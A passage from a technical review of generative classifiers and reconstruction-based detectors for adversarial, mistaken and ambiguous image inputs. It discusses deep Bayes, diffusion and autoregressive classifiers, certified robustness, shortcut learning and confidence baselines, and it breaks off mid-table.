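Deep Bayes was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020. They attacked GBZ with divergence detection, the combination that had performed best. Its robustness was suspect partly because PGD with a budget of 0.5 hadn't reduced the MNIST classifier's accuracy to zero. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same plain grey, which no classifier can withstand, so the attack must have been failing for some reason other than the classifier's robustness.

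The first attack used random perturbations, and accuracy on MNIST fell below 50% after a few thousand attempts per image. The perturbations contributed little to this drop. Deep Bayes draws new random codes each time it classifies an image. With ten codes per class, its scores were so noisy that it mislabelled an unaltered test image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly. At a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one wrong label in 50 attempts is 92%. Using more codes would fix this but would slow classification.

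To find images that fooled the classifier reliably, they looked at the four terms that make up each class's score:

- the reconstruction error;
- the loss of the network that predicts the label from the code;
- the probability of the code under p(z);
- the probability of the code under the encoder.

Only the label network's loss differed much between classes. The reconstruction error, which was supposed to make the classifier robust, had little influence on the label.

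The attack therefore needed to target only the label network. It used PGD to raise that network's loss on the true class, with 100 codes per class instead of ten so that the result would depend less on chance. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST (budget 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (budget 8/255). Although the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector, the detector flagged only 20% of the attacked images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

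For CIFAR-10, a simpler attack fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. It changed the image until its VGG16 features matched those of a clean image from another class. For MNIST, the final attack images each succeeded about 90% of the time, and the failures seemed to come from the classifier's randomness. When the attackers fixed the random codes, the success rate reached 100%.

These attacks did not target marginal or logit detection. On CIFAR-10 this probably makes no difference, since any rule that uses only the VGG16 features should accept an image whose features match those of a clean one. On MNIST, where the model works on pixels, the result doesn't show how well the likelihood rules would detect attacks designed against them.

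GBZ's defeat is also weaker evidence about classifiers whose decoders depend directly on the class. GBZ's decoder never receives the label, so there was little reason to expect its reconstruction errors to differ between classes. Analysis by synthesis has a separate decoder for each digit and chooses a label based mainly on their reconstruction errors. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether their attacks would work on it.

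### Diffusion classifiers

Diffusion models, which became the leading image generators in the early 2020s, gave researchers much better models of p(x|y) for photographs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training adds Gaussian noise ε to an image,

x_t = √α_t · x + σ_t · ε,

where t sets the amount of noise, and the network predicts ε from x_t, t and the label y. (This ε is random noise, unlike the attacker's budget.)

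Predicting the noise is equivalent to reconstructing the image. Subtracting the predicted noise ε̂ from x_t and rescaling gives an estimate x̂ of the clean image, and

‖x̂ − x‖² = (σ_t² / α_t) · ‖ε̂ − ε‖².

A diffusion classifier adds noise to the input, predicts that noise under each label and picks the label with the smallest average error:

p(y|x) = exp(−D_y) / Σ_c exp(−D_c), where D_y = E[w_t · ‖ε̂(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²].

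The average is over noise levels and random noise, and w_t weights the levels. As with a variational autoencoder, −D_y comes from a lower bound on log p(x|y). The formula assumes that all classes are equally common. The network works from the noisy image itself rather than a short code. With little noise, it can restore most of the picture whatever the label is, but it depends more on the label as the noise increases.

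#### Robustness on CIFAR-10

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested this classifier on 512 CIFAR-10 images. It also added a clean-up step, which changes each pixel's value by up to 8/255 so that the model predicts the noise better when it isn't given a label. The times are for one image on a single graphics card.

| System | Clean images | l-infinity budget 8/255 | l2 budget 0.5 | Seconds |
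|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained network for l-infinity | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 0.01 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 9.76 |
| Clean-up, then ordinary classifier | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 0.10 |
| Clean-up, then diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 1.43 |

The combined system is faster than the plain diffusion classifier because it uses a modified network that predicts the noise for all ten labels at once.

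Most of the l-infinity robustness seems to depend on the clean-up step, which doesn't compare classes. The diffusion classifier alone kept only 35.9% accuracy under l-infinity attacks, and replacing the ordinary classifier with a diffusion classifier after the clean-up added four percentage points.

Still, the diffusion classifier may contribute more than those four points. The clean-up picks a random noise level at each step. When Chen and colleagues averaged over all the levels instead, the accuracy of the version with an ordinary classifier fell from 71.7% to 2.3%, so its apparent robustness depended heavily on the random choice. The same change reduced the accuracy of a slower version of the combined system only from 80.1% to 73.2%.

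Another experiment supports the idea that learning to predict noise matters. When Chen and colleagues trained a version of the modified network to separate the classes directly, it labelled 82.5% of clean test images correctly but none of the attacked ones. Generative classifiers aren't automatically robust either. SBGC, an earlier one that also uses a diffusion-type model to compute likelihoods, labelled 95.0% of clean images correctly and 0% of attacked ones.

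They also derived what an optimal diffusion classifier would compute, and found that it withstood every attack within these perturbation limits. This optimal model fits both the test and training images, so it effectively compares an attacked image with its own original. The result shows that the formula isn't the weak point, but gives little evidence of how a trained model will classify new images.

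#### How hard the attacks tried

The clean-up process is difficult to attack because computing exact gradients through it takes a lot of memory. The main tests computed gradients as if the process left the image unchanged. Chen and colleagues could check this shortcut only with one clean-up step instead of five. In that check, accuracy was 69.5% under attack with exact gradients and 69.9% with the shortcut. The small difference is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the shortcut works as well against the full five-step system.

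Chen and colleagues also tried the feature-matching idea that had helped to defeat deep Bayes. Accuracy under this attack was 90.0%, slightly above the 89.9% on clean images. An attack that has no effect is poor evidence of robustness, because it may not suit the model. The same study shows how much a defence's measured accuracy can depend on the attack. DiffPure, a rival defence that uses a diffusion model to clean images, had a reported accuracy of 71.3%, which Chen and colleagues cut to 44.5% with exact gradients and better settings.

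The system has no detector, so every successful attack goes undetected. At an attack budget of 8/255, it mislabelled 24.3% of attacked images. The three-check capsule network missed 28.9% of detector-aware attacks at the same budget, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the attacks on the capsule network were targeted. A threshold on the winning label's noise-prediction error could turn a diffusion classifier into a detector, much like logit detection. The error would have to be measured on the image before the clean-up step, because that step is designed to lower it.

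#### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation smaller than a given size, called the radius, can change the label, whatever attack produces it. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) began by proving a limit on how fast a diffusion classifier's probabilities can change as the image changes. The resulting l2 radius averaged only 0.156 and could never exceed 0.39.

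They got larger radii with randomised smoothing, which classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Let p_A be a lower bound on the winner's share of the votes and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the label can't change within an l2 radius of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.58.

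Ordinary diffusion classifiers expect clean inputs, so the team derived new likelihood bounds for noisy ones. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, the new classifier got 91.2% right without an attack. It was provably right on 82.2% for any perturbation within a radius of 0.25, on 70.7% within 0.5 and on 54.5% within 0.75. On ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, it was provably right on 46.3% within 0.25 and 38.3% within 0.5.

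These guarantees also hold against future attacks, apart from a small statistical error from using a finite number of copies. But they cover only small changes. Moving every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l2 size of 1.74, far outside the certified radii, so the certificates don't confirm the 75.7% result. Computing a certificate also takes 10⁸ to 10⁹ runs of the network per CIFAR-10 image. At 1,000 runs per second, 10⁸ runs would take more than a day.

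### Autoregressive classifiers

An autoregressive model avoids the repeated noise predictions. It breaks an image into a sequence of discrete tokens and predicts each one from those before it. The log-likelihood under a label is then an exact sum:

log p(x|y) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y).

One run of the network per class gives the whole sum. The score now measures how predictable the image's tokens are if the label is right, instead of the distance between the image and a reconstruction.

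*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) used an autoregressive model that predicts a coarse version of the image first and then finer ones. The coarse versions are enough to rule out most classes, so only a few candidates need the full calculation. On 100 ImageNet classes, this classifier reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a diffusion classifier that needed 89 times as much computation. ResNet-50, an ordinary CNN, reached 91.9% with about a thousandth of the autoregressive classifier's computation.

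Using tokens also makes the likelihood sensitive to small changes. When the team added slight noise to an image's internal features, the decoded picture looked almost the same, but 69% of its tokens changed and the likelihood changed noticeably. Averaging over several noisy versions raised accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3% before any other improvements. An attacker might be able to exploit this sensitivity, but the team's comparisons used unfamiliar kinds of images, not deliberate attacks.

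The autoregressive classifier didn't share the diffusion classifier's advantage on those images. On sketches instead of photographs, the diffusion classifier got 53.7% right, ResNet-50 45.5% and the autoregressive classifier 34.0%. The team suggests that the diffusion classifier is robust because it learns to remove noise, not simply because it models p(x|y).

The token scores are useful for checking labels because comparing each token's probability with and without the label shows which parts of the image support it. For a photograph of a little blue heron, the resulting map showed the regions that favoured "heron" over "goose".

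### Resistance to shortcuts

A classifier can also make mistakes without an attacker if it learns a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies a class but doesn't define it. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, few of the men are blond, so a classifier trained to recognise blond hair may learn to rely on the person's sex and misclassify blond men.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared the two kinds of classifier on five datasets with problems like this. Its generative classifiers were diffusion models for images and an autoregressive model for text, with the label as the first token. The table gives accuracy on the group or setting where the shortcut helps least.

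| Dataset | Standard discriminative training | Best discriminative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds against misleading backgrounds) | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue from a new hospital) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

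They attribute the advantage to what each model has to learn. Once a shortcut gives the right label for most training examples, a discriminative classifier has little more to learn from those examples, while a generative classifier still has to account for the rest of the image or text. On CivilComments, the training signal from the majority of examples quickly faded for the discriminative model but not for the generative one. Training a model to predict the text as well as the label, without making the text depend on the label, didn't help. Accuracy on the hardest group was 35.4% with the extra task and 35.7% without it.

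Generative classifiers are less accurate than discriminative ones on some data. On CivilComments, the generative classifier's overall accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for standard training. In a simplified model with artificial data, the generative method did better when the true feature consistently indicated the class. When that feature varied more within each class, the discriminative method did better both on familiar data and on the group where the shortcut failed.

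## Ordinary mistakes and ambiguous inputs

Classifiers also mislabel unaltered images. Qin and colleagues published results for clean MNIST digits alongside those for corrupted ones, and the clean results show how many of these errors the reconstruction test catches. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Network | Wrong labels | Wrong and not flagged | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
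| Capsule network | 0.6% | 0.2% | 67% |
| CNN+CR | 0.7% | 0.3% | 57% |
| CNN+R | 0.6% | 0.4% | 33% |

These percentages are based on very few images. The MNIST test set has 10,000 digits, so 0.6% is about 60 errors and 0.2% about 20. With rounding alone, the capsule network's share could be from 55% to 77%, CNN+CR's from 46% to 67% and CNN+R's from 18% to 46%. Conditioning on the label probably helps here, since the ranges for the capsule network and CNN+R don't overlap. The gap between the capsule network and CNN+CR could easily be noise.

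### What the flags cost

The threshold flags about 5% of clean images, or 500 of the 10,000. For the capsule network, only about 40 of those 500 (8%) are misclassified, so a person checking the flagged images would mostly see correct labels.

That is still much better than checking digits at random, because 500 random digits would include only about three errors. The error rate among the 9,500 digits that pass is 0.2%, down from 0.6% for all the digits. Whether this is worth 460 false alarms depends on how serious a misclassified digit is.

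Only 8% of the flagged images are errors, mainly because the classifier makes so few mistakes. If it mislabelled 600 digits instead of 60, and the detector still caught two-thirds of the errors and flagged the same share of correct labels, the detector would flag about 835 images. Of these, 400, or 48%, would be errors.

### Softmax confidence as a competitor

A much simpler rule, which needs no decoder, flags the images with the lowest softmax confidence, a score the classifier already computes. Qin and colleagues' table of clean errors doesn't include this rule, so we can't tell from the 67% whether the decoder adds anything. Later work on related scores suggests that confidence is hard to outperform.

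Most of this work reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct label. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a CNN on CIFAR-10 that misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. Softmax confidence detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for the distance between an image's internal features and the average features of its predicted class. This distance is a crude version of the reconstruction test, equivalent to using a decoder that produces one fixed reconstruction per class, with no pose vector to adjust it.

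Ranking images by a combination of distance, confidence and entropy (how evenly the softmax spreads its probability) gave an AUROC of 0.881, worse than ranking by confidence alone. Gogulapati also set thresholds meant to keep the error rate among accepted images below 5%. Entropy alone rejected 1,518 images, about 534 of them errors, while the combined score rejected 1,939 without catching more errors. The experiment covers one network and one training run, and another distance measure might have worked better.

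Pohland and Tomlin (2024) provide a closer test in *PaRCE*. They trained an autoencoder whose encoder has the same structure as the classifier, compared its reconstruction error with the usual range for each class, and multiplied the result by the softmax confidence. On images of a simulated moon, this score was worse than confidence alone at separating correct from incorrect labels, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.91. On German speed-limit signs, both had an AUROC of 0.97.

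Reconstruction was far more useful on unfamiliar images. For pictures of the moon with unfamiliar buildings and people on it, the combined score distinguished them from correctly classified images with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.76 for softmax confidence. There was no gain on the speed signs (0.94 for both), perhaps because the unfamiliar sign, a 20 km/h limit, looked so much like the others.

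In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a wider range of scores. They mixed CIFAR-100 test images with images from other datasets and scored each system on accepting only the CIFAR-100 images it had labelled correctly. Adding a second score to softmax confidence raised the best result from 57.0 to 59.2 out of 100 when the other images were very different, such as digits and textures. When they resembled CIFAR-100, the best result rose only from 67.4 to 67.7. These gains are optimistic because the metric uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data itself.

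#### What a residual adds to confidence

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for information that softmax confidence lacks. Their detector, CANARY, takes the features in a classifier's last hidden layer and reconstructs them from their 512 main directions of variation, as a linear autoencoder would. It keeps the remainder that the reconstruction leaves out, measures its distance from the remainders of correctly classified training images in the predicted class, and combines that distance with the softmax confidence.

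One study compared 20 detectors on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other changes, and on two collections of unusual pictures. Softmax confidence beat every detector that used feature distances alone. CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 tests, but its gains were usually very small. It raised the average AUROC from 0.854 to 0.855 on one strong network and from 0.832 to 0.841 on a weaker one.

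Shin and Kim found that conditioning the distance on the predicted class raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence. Softmax confidence already measures how well the classes separate, so a class-conditional score partly repeats it. Class-conditional reconstruction may overlap with confidence in the same way for errors on clean inputs, though none of these comparisons tested a decoder like the capsule network's.

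*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and similarly concludes that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at finding wrong labels. The case for using the reconstruction test is therefore stronger for detecting attacks and strange inputs than for detecting ordinary mistakes.

#### Errors that belong to the dataset

Some apparent classifier mistakes are labeling errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined the effect of building a difficult benchmark from images that a classifier gets wrong. In one pool of 9,766 images, 6.5% had wrong labels, compared with 28% of the 989 images selected this way.

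If the recorded label is wrong and the classifier is right, a good reconstruction test should pass the image, and the scoring will then count it as an undetected error. There are only about 20 undetected errors on MNIST, so a few wrong labels would noticeably change the result.

Reconstruction can also help find mistaken labels. *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024) trains an autoencoder for each class and uses the ratios between their reconstruction errors. If the autoencoder for 8s reconstructs an image labeled 3 far better than the autoencoder for 3s does, the label is worth checking.

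### Images that fit two classes

The reconstruction test relies on a wrong label producing a bad reconstruction, which doesn't always happen with ambiguous images. A handwritten 4 whose top nearly closes can also pass for a 9, so a decoder may redraw it well from either label.

The earlier four-pixel example shows the problem. Its decoder for A lights only the left pair of pixels, its decoder for B lights only the right pair, and the threshold is 0.3.

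| Image | Error under A | Error under B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear A (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 1.27 |
| Faint (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The faint image passes under either label because both decoders can produce a nearly black picture, but the detector flags the grey image under both labels because it fits neither class. A generative classifier with equally common classes would assign both images the same probabilities, 50% A and 50% B, so class probabilities alone can't distinguish an image that fits two classes from a blend that fits none.

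An image can fit two classes only if some drawings of one class are close to drawings of the other. If the image is within 0.3 of a drawing of an A and within 0.3 of a drawing of a B, those two drawings are at most 0.6 apart. In this example, they are that close only when both are faint. Among real digits, drawings of a 4 and a 9 can be close even at full brightness, but drawings of a 0 and a 1 probably can't.

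Comparing an image's errors under different labels catches ambiguity that the threshold misses. The clear A's error is nine times as large under B as under A, but the faint image's two errors are equal. A detector could flag any image whose two lowest errors are nearly equal. The local best check doesn't do this because it only finds the lowest error and ignores the margin.

People may have to judge whether a misclassified image is an ordinary mistake or an ambiguous input. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used 364 human assessors to judge generated test images. One of its examples of a misclassified "9" is still a 9, so the classifier is clearly wrong. The mistake is less clear in two other examples, because one has become a different digit and the other isn't a digit at all.

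### Two rules for two kinds of error

Li and colleagues, who designed the deep Bayes classifier, argued that a wrong label must show up in one of two ways. If the classifier labels an unambiguous picture of a cat "dog", logit detection should reject the picture. If the picture is ambiguous, its joint probability with "dog" may be normal, but "cat" will also have a substantial share of the probability.

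Divergence detection is meant for the ambiguous case. For each class c, it averages the classifier's output probabilities over the training images of that class. Call this average p̄_c. For a new image with predicted class c, it measures how far the image's own probabilities p(x) depart from the average, for example with the KL divergence:

KL(p̄_c ‖ p(x)) = Σᵢ p̄_c,ᵢ · log(p̄_c,ᵢ / pᵢ(x)).

It rejects the image if the divergence exceeds the mean for that class by more than a chosen number of standard deviations.

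Suppose the average output for class A is 98% A and 2% B. An image scored 99% A and 1% B has a divergence of 0.004 from that average, while one scored 50% for each class has a divergence of 0.60 and stands out. An image scored 99.9999% A has a divergence of 0.18, so the rule can also reject unusually confident predictions. The rule uses only the output probabilities and works with any classifier. It is much like a confidence threshold set separately for each class.

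On MNIST, the KL rule caught more than 95% of successful Carlini-Wagner attacks on every classifier that Li and colleagues tested. Many of the digits altered to fool generative classifiers also looked ambiguous to people. But the detection rate is weak evidence that the rule detects ambiguity, because a Carlini-Wagner attack stops soon after the wrong class overtakes the right one. This leaves the two classes nearly tied whether or not the image looks ambiguous to a person. An attacker can avoid the tie by pushing the image further past the decision boundary.

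In an artificial example with two overlapping rings of points, a version of the rule that used a different distance, total variation, rejected the areas where the rings cross. Combined with the likelihood rules, it left few doubtful regions. But the model's form closely matched the process that generated this data.

#### Confident mistakes with normal likelihood

With a perfect model, the two rules would catch nearly all errors, because any label that passed both would be highly probable given the image. Some errors would still get through, since a label with a 99% probability is wrong one time in a hundred.

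A nearly perfect model gives no such assurance. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues proved this in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019), using a construction based on balls and shells. The numbers below are an invented example of this construction in 100 dimensions.

Class 0 has 1% of its points in a ball of radius 1 and 99% in a shell around it, between radii 1 and 1.1. Class 1 has 0.1% of its points in the same ball and the rest between radii 2 and 3. The classes are equally common, so the odds are ten to one that a point in the ball belongs to class 0.

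The model describes class 1 exactly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell. In 100 dimensions, the ball has only 1/1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 0.007%, of their combined volume. The model therefore assigns far too little class 0 probability to the ball and labels every point there "1" with 93% confidence. The likelihood there is no lower than in the shell, so a rule that rejects low-likelihood inputs would not single out these points.

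About 0.5% of all natural inputs in this example are class 0 points in the ball, which the model mislabels without any attack. Nearly half of all inputs are class 0 points in the shell, and an attacker can make the model mislabel any of them by moving it inwards by at most 0.1. Even so, the model is close to the data by the usual measure, with a KL divergence of about 0.02. Fetaya and colleagues prove that, with enough dimensions, such a model can be arbitrarily close to the data and arbitrarily confident in its mistakes.

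The construction rules out a general guarantee, but doesn't show how often real models make such mistakes. Experiments with trained models point to a more practical weakness. When Fetaya and colleagues paired test images with their most likely wrong labels, the resulting likelihoods looked normal. A log-likelihood margin of about 14 (in natural logarithms) over each other class is enough to give the right class a probability of 99.999% among ten classes, but the log-likelihoods of whole images run into the thousands and vary by much more than 14 from one image to the next.

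The likelihood rule only compares the input's likelihood under the predicted class with a threshold, so it can accept a wrong label even when the likelihood is much higher under another class. Comparing the likelihoods under different classes would reveal the mistake.

### Blending two real images

Fetaya and colleagues also tested whether models recognise images that fit neither class. They took two correctly classified images, x₀ and x₁, from different classes and mixed them pixel by pixel:

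x_α = α · x₁ + (1 − α) · x₀.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the picture changes from the first image to the second. Halfway, it looks like a double exposure. A good model should assign a high likelihood to the real images at the ends and a low likelihood to the blends between them.

In the four-pixel example, the lower of the two reconstruction errors is 0 at (1, 1, 0, 0), rises to 0.71 halfway along the path to (0, 0, 1, 1), and falls back to 0 at the end. It is above the threshold of 0.3 when α is between about 0.21 and 0.79.

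The experiment used flow models, which convert an image into a code by reversible steps and can compute the image's likelihood exactly. Because the steps are reversible, a flow reconstructs every image perfectly, so the test has to use likelihood instead of reconstruction error. The team sampled 100 values of α for each pair of images.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of images | 1,487 | 1,179 |
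| Paths that stay above the likelihood threshold throughout | 0.5% | 100% |
| Real test images above the threshold | 100% | 78.6% |

On MNIST, the likelihood dropped between the two digits on nearly every path, and the probabilities of both classes fell quickly. On CIFAR-10, the model rejected no blends on any path and gave them a slightly higher likelihood, on average, than real photographs. A lenient threshold can't explain this, since the same threshold rejected 21.4% of real test images. Fetaya and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how much of the variation among images the class label accounts for.

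The open paths also help an attacker. The boundary attack starts from a real image of the target class and moves towards the image under attack while keeping the target label. When the team also made it avoid low-likelihood images, it succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 and never on MNIST.

Divergence detection would catch some of the CIFAR-10 blends, because the predicted label must change somewhere along each path, and near that point two classes have similar probabilities. But a blend that is mostly ship can still get a confident "ship" label, and then neither rule would flag it, despite the faint deer across it.

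### Testing detectors on ambiguous images

Blends of this kind are easy to make, but they aren't truly ambiguous. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a real chance of being correct, regardless of what a classifier outputs. An image that belongs to no class is invalid instead.

Existing test sets contain too few ambiguous images to measure how well detectors find them. Weiss and his co-authors took the 300 MNIST test digits with the most evenly spread softmax probabilities and picked the 18 that looked most ambiguous, but only a few of those were clearly ambiguous. Many of the other 282 were ordinary digits that were difficult for the classifier, so an image can have evenly spread probabilities without being ambiguous.

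#### How AmbiGuess makes an ambiguous digit

AmbiGuess trains autoencoders on two classes at a time, such as 3s and 8s. An extra network, the discriminator, pushes the encoder to place the codes of the two classes in two clusters with a gap between them. Because there are only two classes, no third digit can occupy the gap, so codes from it tend to decode into pictures with features of both digits, such as an 8 with one loop partly open.

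The discriminator also estimates how probable each class is for a given code. AmbiGuess keeps a test image only if the two probabilities differ by at most 0.25, so a 60–40 split qualifies but a 70–30 split doesn't. To get varied images, it samples more often where a small change in the code changes the image a lot.

Weiss and colleagues trained 20 autoencoders for each pair of classes and generated 10,000 ambiguous test images each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, plus 20,000 training images. They trained classifiers on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous images. The two most probable classes were exactly the intended pair for 95% of the ambiguous test images on MNIST and 87% on Fashion-MNIST.

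The ambiguous digits are more convincing than the ambiguous clothes. Weiss and colleagues looked through 300 images from each set and judged only a few of the digits to be clearly unambiguous or invalid. Most of the Fashion-MNIST images looked like one item laid over another, because hardly any real object could be either a shoe or a bag. By the distinction drawn above, many of these are blends that fit neither class. No outside group labelled either set.

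#### Sixteen detectors compared

They tested 16 detectors on these images and on adversarial, corrupted and invalid ones. For the invalid images, they gave pictures of clothes to digit classifiers and pictures of digits to clothes classifiers. Each cell gives the AUROC for distinguishing such images from ordinary ones, first on MNIST and then on Fashion-MNIST.

| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Invalid |
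|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.49 |
| Feature density within the predicted class | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.86 |

The autoencoder was very good at finding adversarial digits but little better than guessing on ambiguous ones. An ambiguous digit consists of normal strokes on a black background, which an autoencoder trained on digits can redraw.

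Conditioning on the predicted class didn't solve the problem. The detector in the last row compares the classifier's internal features with those of training images from the predicted class. Its AUROC was 0.17, which means that in about five out of six pairs of one ambiguous and one ordinary digit, it rated the ambiguous digit as more normal. None of the 16 detectors used class-conditional reconstruction, but this one also relies on how well an image fits the predicted label.

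The comparison favours softmax in one respect, because the classifiers had trained on thousands of ambiguous images and could learn to split their probability between two classes. Classifiers trained only on ordinary digits were less uncertain about ambiguous images. Their average entropy was 0.73 instead of 1.22, still far above the 0.10 for ordinary digits. The ambiguous images may also have been unusually hard for distance-based detectors, because a decoder generated them and they may lack the small irregularities of real handwriting.

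Even with these reservations, the two kinds of detector complement each other. A system can run both a reconstruction test and a confidence test, though this produces more false alarms. If each flags 5% of clean images, together they will flag between 5% and 10%.

Keeping the two alarms separate is also useful because they call for different responses. Weiss and colleagues give the example of software that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If the image is an ordinary scan but doesn't contain enough information to decide, the software can report a probability, and the patient can choose whether to have more tests. If the image isn't an ultrasound scan, the software shouldn't report one.

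## Why the test weakens on complex images

An MNIST image is a few white strokes on black, and a decoder given the digit's label and style can redraw nearly all of it. A photograph of a ship also contains water, sky and perhaps a harbour wall, and the label "ship" gives the decoder little information about these. The reconstruction error then depends mostly on how hard the scene is to redraw and only slightly on whether the label is right.

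### Pixel distance on photographs

When Frosst and colleagues introduced the detector in 2018, they acknowledged that two CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images can have similar content and still be far apart in l2 distance, and that the method needs a solution to this before it can scale up. Qin and colleagues also described pixel distance as a shortcoming on SVHN, because it is a less meaningful measure of visual similarity for larger colour images.

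An extreme case is a 32-by-32 colour picture of a fence whose one-pixel-wide slats alternate between black and white. Moving the fence sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1, which gives an l2 distance of √3,072 ≈ 55, the largest possible for images of this size. Replacing a white 8-by-8 object with a black one changes the content far more, but the distance is only √192 ≈ 14. The l2 distance therefore penalises a decoder more for drawing the right fence one pixel off than for drawing the wrong object.

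A short code also can't describe a whole scene. Sixteen numbers can describe the slant and thickness of a digit, but not every wave behind a ship. When Sabour and colleagues tested their capsule network on CIFAR-10 in 2017, an ensemble of seven networks mislabelled 10.6% of the images. They noted that capsules tend to account for everything in an image, but that CIFAR-10 backgrounds vary too much for a network of reasonable size to model.

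Background capsules give the decoder more information about the scene, but they provide it regardless of the label. Correctly labelled photographs have large reconstruction errors when the code is short, but lengthening the code can give wrongly labelled photographs small errors.

### Adding a background to the four-pixel example

The original four-pixel image, (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1), has a squared error of 0.02 under the correct label A and 1.62 under the wrong label B. If the image also had 3,000 background pixels, and the decoder missed each of them by a typical amount r under either label, the background would add 3,000r² to both squared errors.

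| Typical background error r | Total error under A (correct) | Total error under B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (plain scene) | 2.20 | 2.53 |
| 0.05 (average scene) | 2.74 | 3.02 |
| 0.06 (busy scene) | 3.29 | 3.52 |

The wrong label raises the error of an average image by only 0.28, while the errors of correctly labelled images range from 2.20 to 3.29. A wrongly labelled image with a plain background therefore has a lower error than a correctly labelled one with a busy background.

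If r is spread evenly between 0.04 and 0.06, a threshold of about 3.23 flags 5% of correctly labelled images but catches only 29% of the wrong labels. Without the background, a threshold of 0.3 easily separated right labels from wrong ones.

The test fails here because some scenes are consistently harder to reconstruct than others, so the total error varies by much more than the label's contribution. The number of pixels alone would not cause this. If r were 0.05 in every image and the pixel errors were independent and Gaussian, the squared background error would average 7.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.19, and the extra 1.6 from the wrong label would stand out clearly. An attacker who can choose which image to alter can exploit this variation between scenes by picking one with a plain background.

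### How little the label adds to the likelihood

Models that compute likelihoods instead of reconstruction errors have a similar problem. The negative base-2 logarithm of an image's likelihood is the number of bits an ideal compression scheme based on the model would need to store it. One of the flow models that Fetaya and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.53 bits for each of an image's 3,072 values, or about 10,800 bits in total.

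With ten equally common classes, knowing the correct label saves at most log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 of these bits, or 0.03% of the total. This is because p(x) is the average of the ten values of p(x|y), so no p(x|y) can be more than ten times p(x). A model trained only to maximise likelihood therefore gains almost nothing by learning to use the label. Fetaya and colleagues also trained PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, in this way. It needed only 3.05 bits per value but classified just 25.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

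This limit applies to the gain from the right label, not to the loss from a wrong one. A model could in principle make a ship labelled "deer" thousands of bits less likely than the same ship labelled "ship". But even a very confident classifier doesn't need such a large gap. The margin of about 14 given in the previous section, which is enough for a probability of 99.999%, comes from

ln(10) + ln(0.99999 / 0.00001) ≈ 13.8,

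which is about 20 bits. (The paper gives this gap as "about 6", which matches base-10 logarithms.)

A gap of 20 bits is far too small for the likelihood threshold to detect. Fetaya and colleagues set their CIFAR-10 threshold at 4 bits per value, so an average image could become about 1,400 bits less likely before the detector rejected it. This is why the likelihoods under wrong labels looked normal in the previous section, where their histogram overlapped the one for correct labels.

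The label also carries little of the information in an MNIST image. A digit takes about 1,000 bits in their model, and the label's 3.3 bits are only 0.3% of that. The label's small share therefore can't by itself explain why the same kind of model did so much better on digits.

### Digits on photographic backgrounds

To find out what makes CIFAR-10 harder, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black background of MNIST digits with random CIFAR-10 photographs, converted to greyscale. The pixels that identify the digit stayed the same, so classification remained easy, but the model had to account for the photograph too. They also blurred the photographs by different amounts to control their level of detail.

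| Images | Accuracy | Bits per value |
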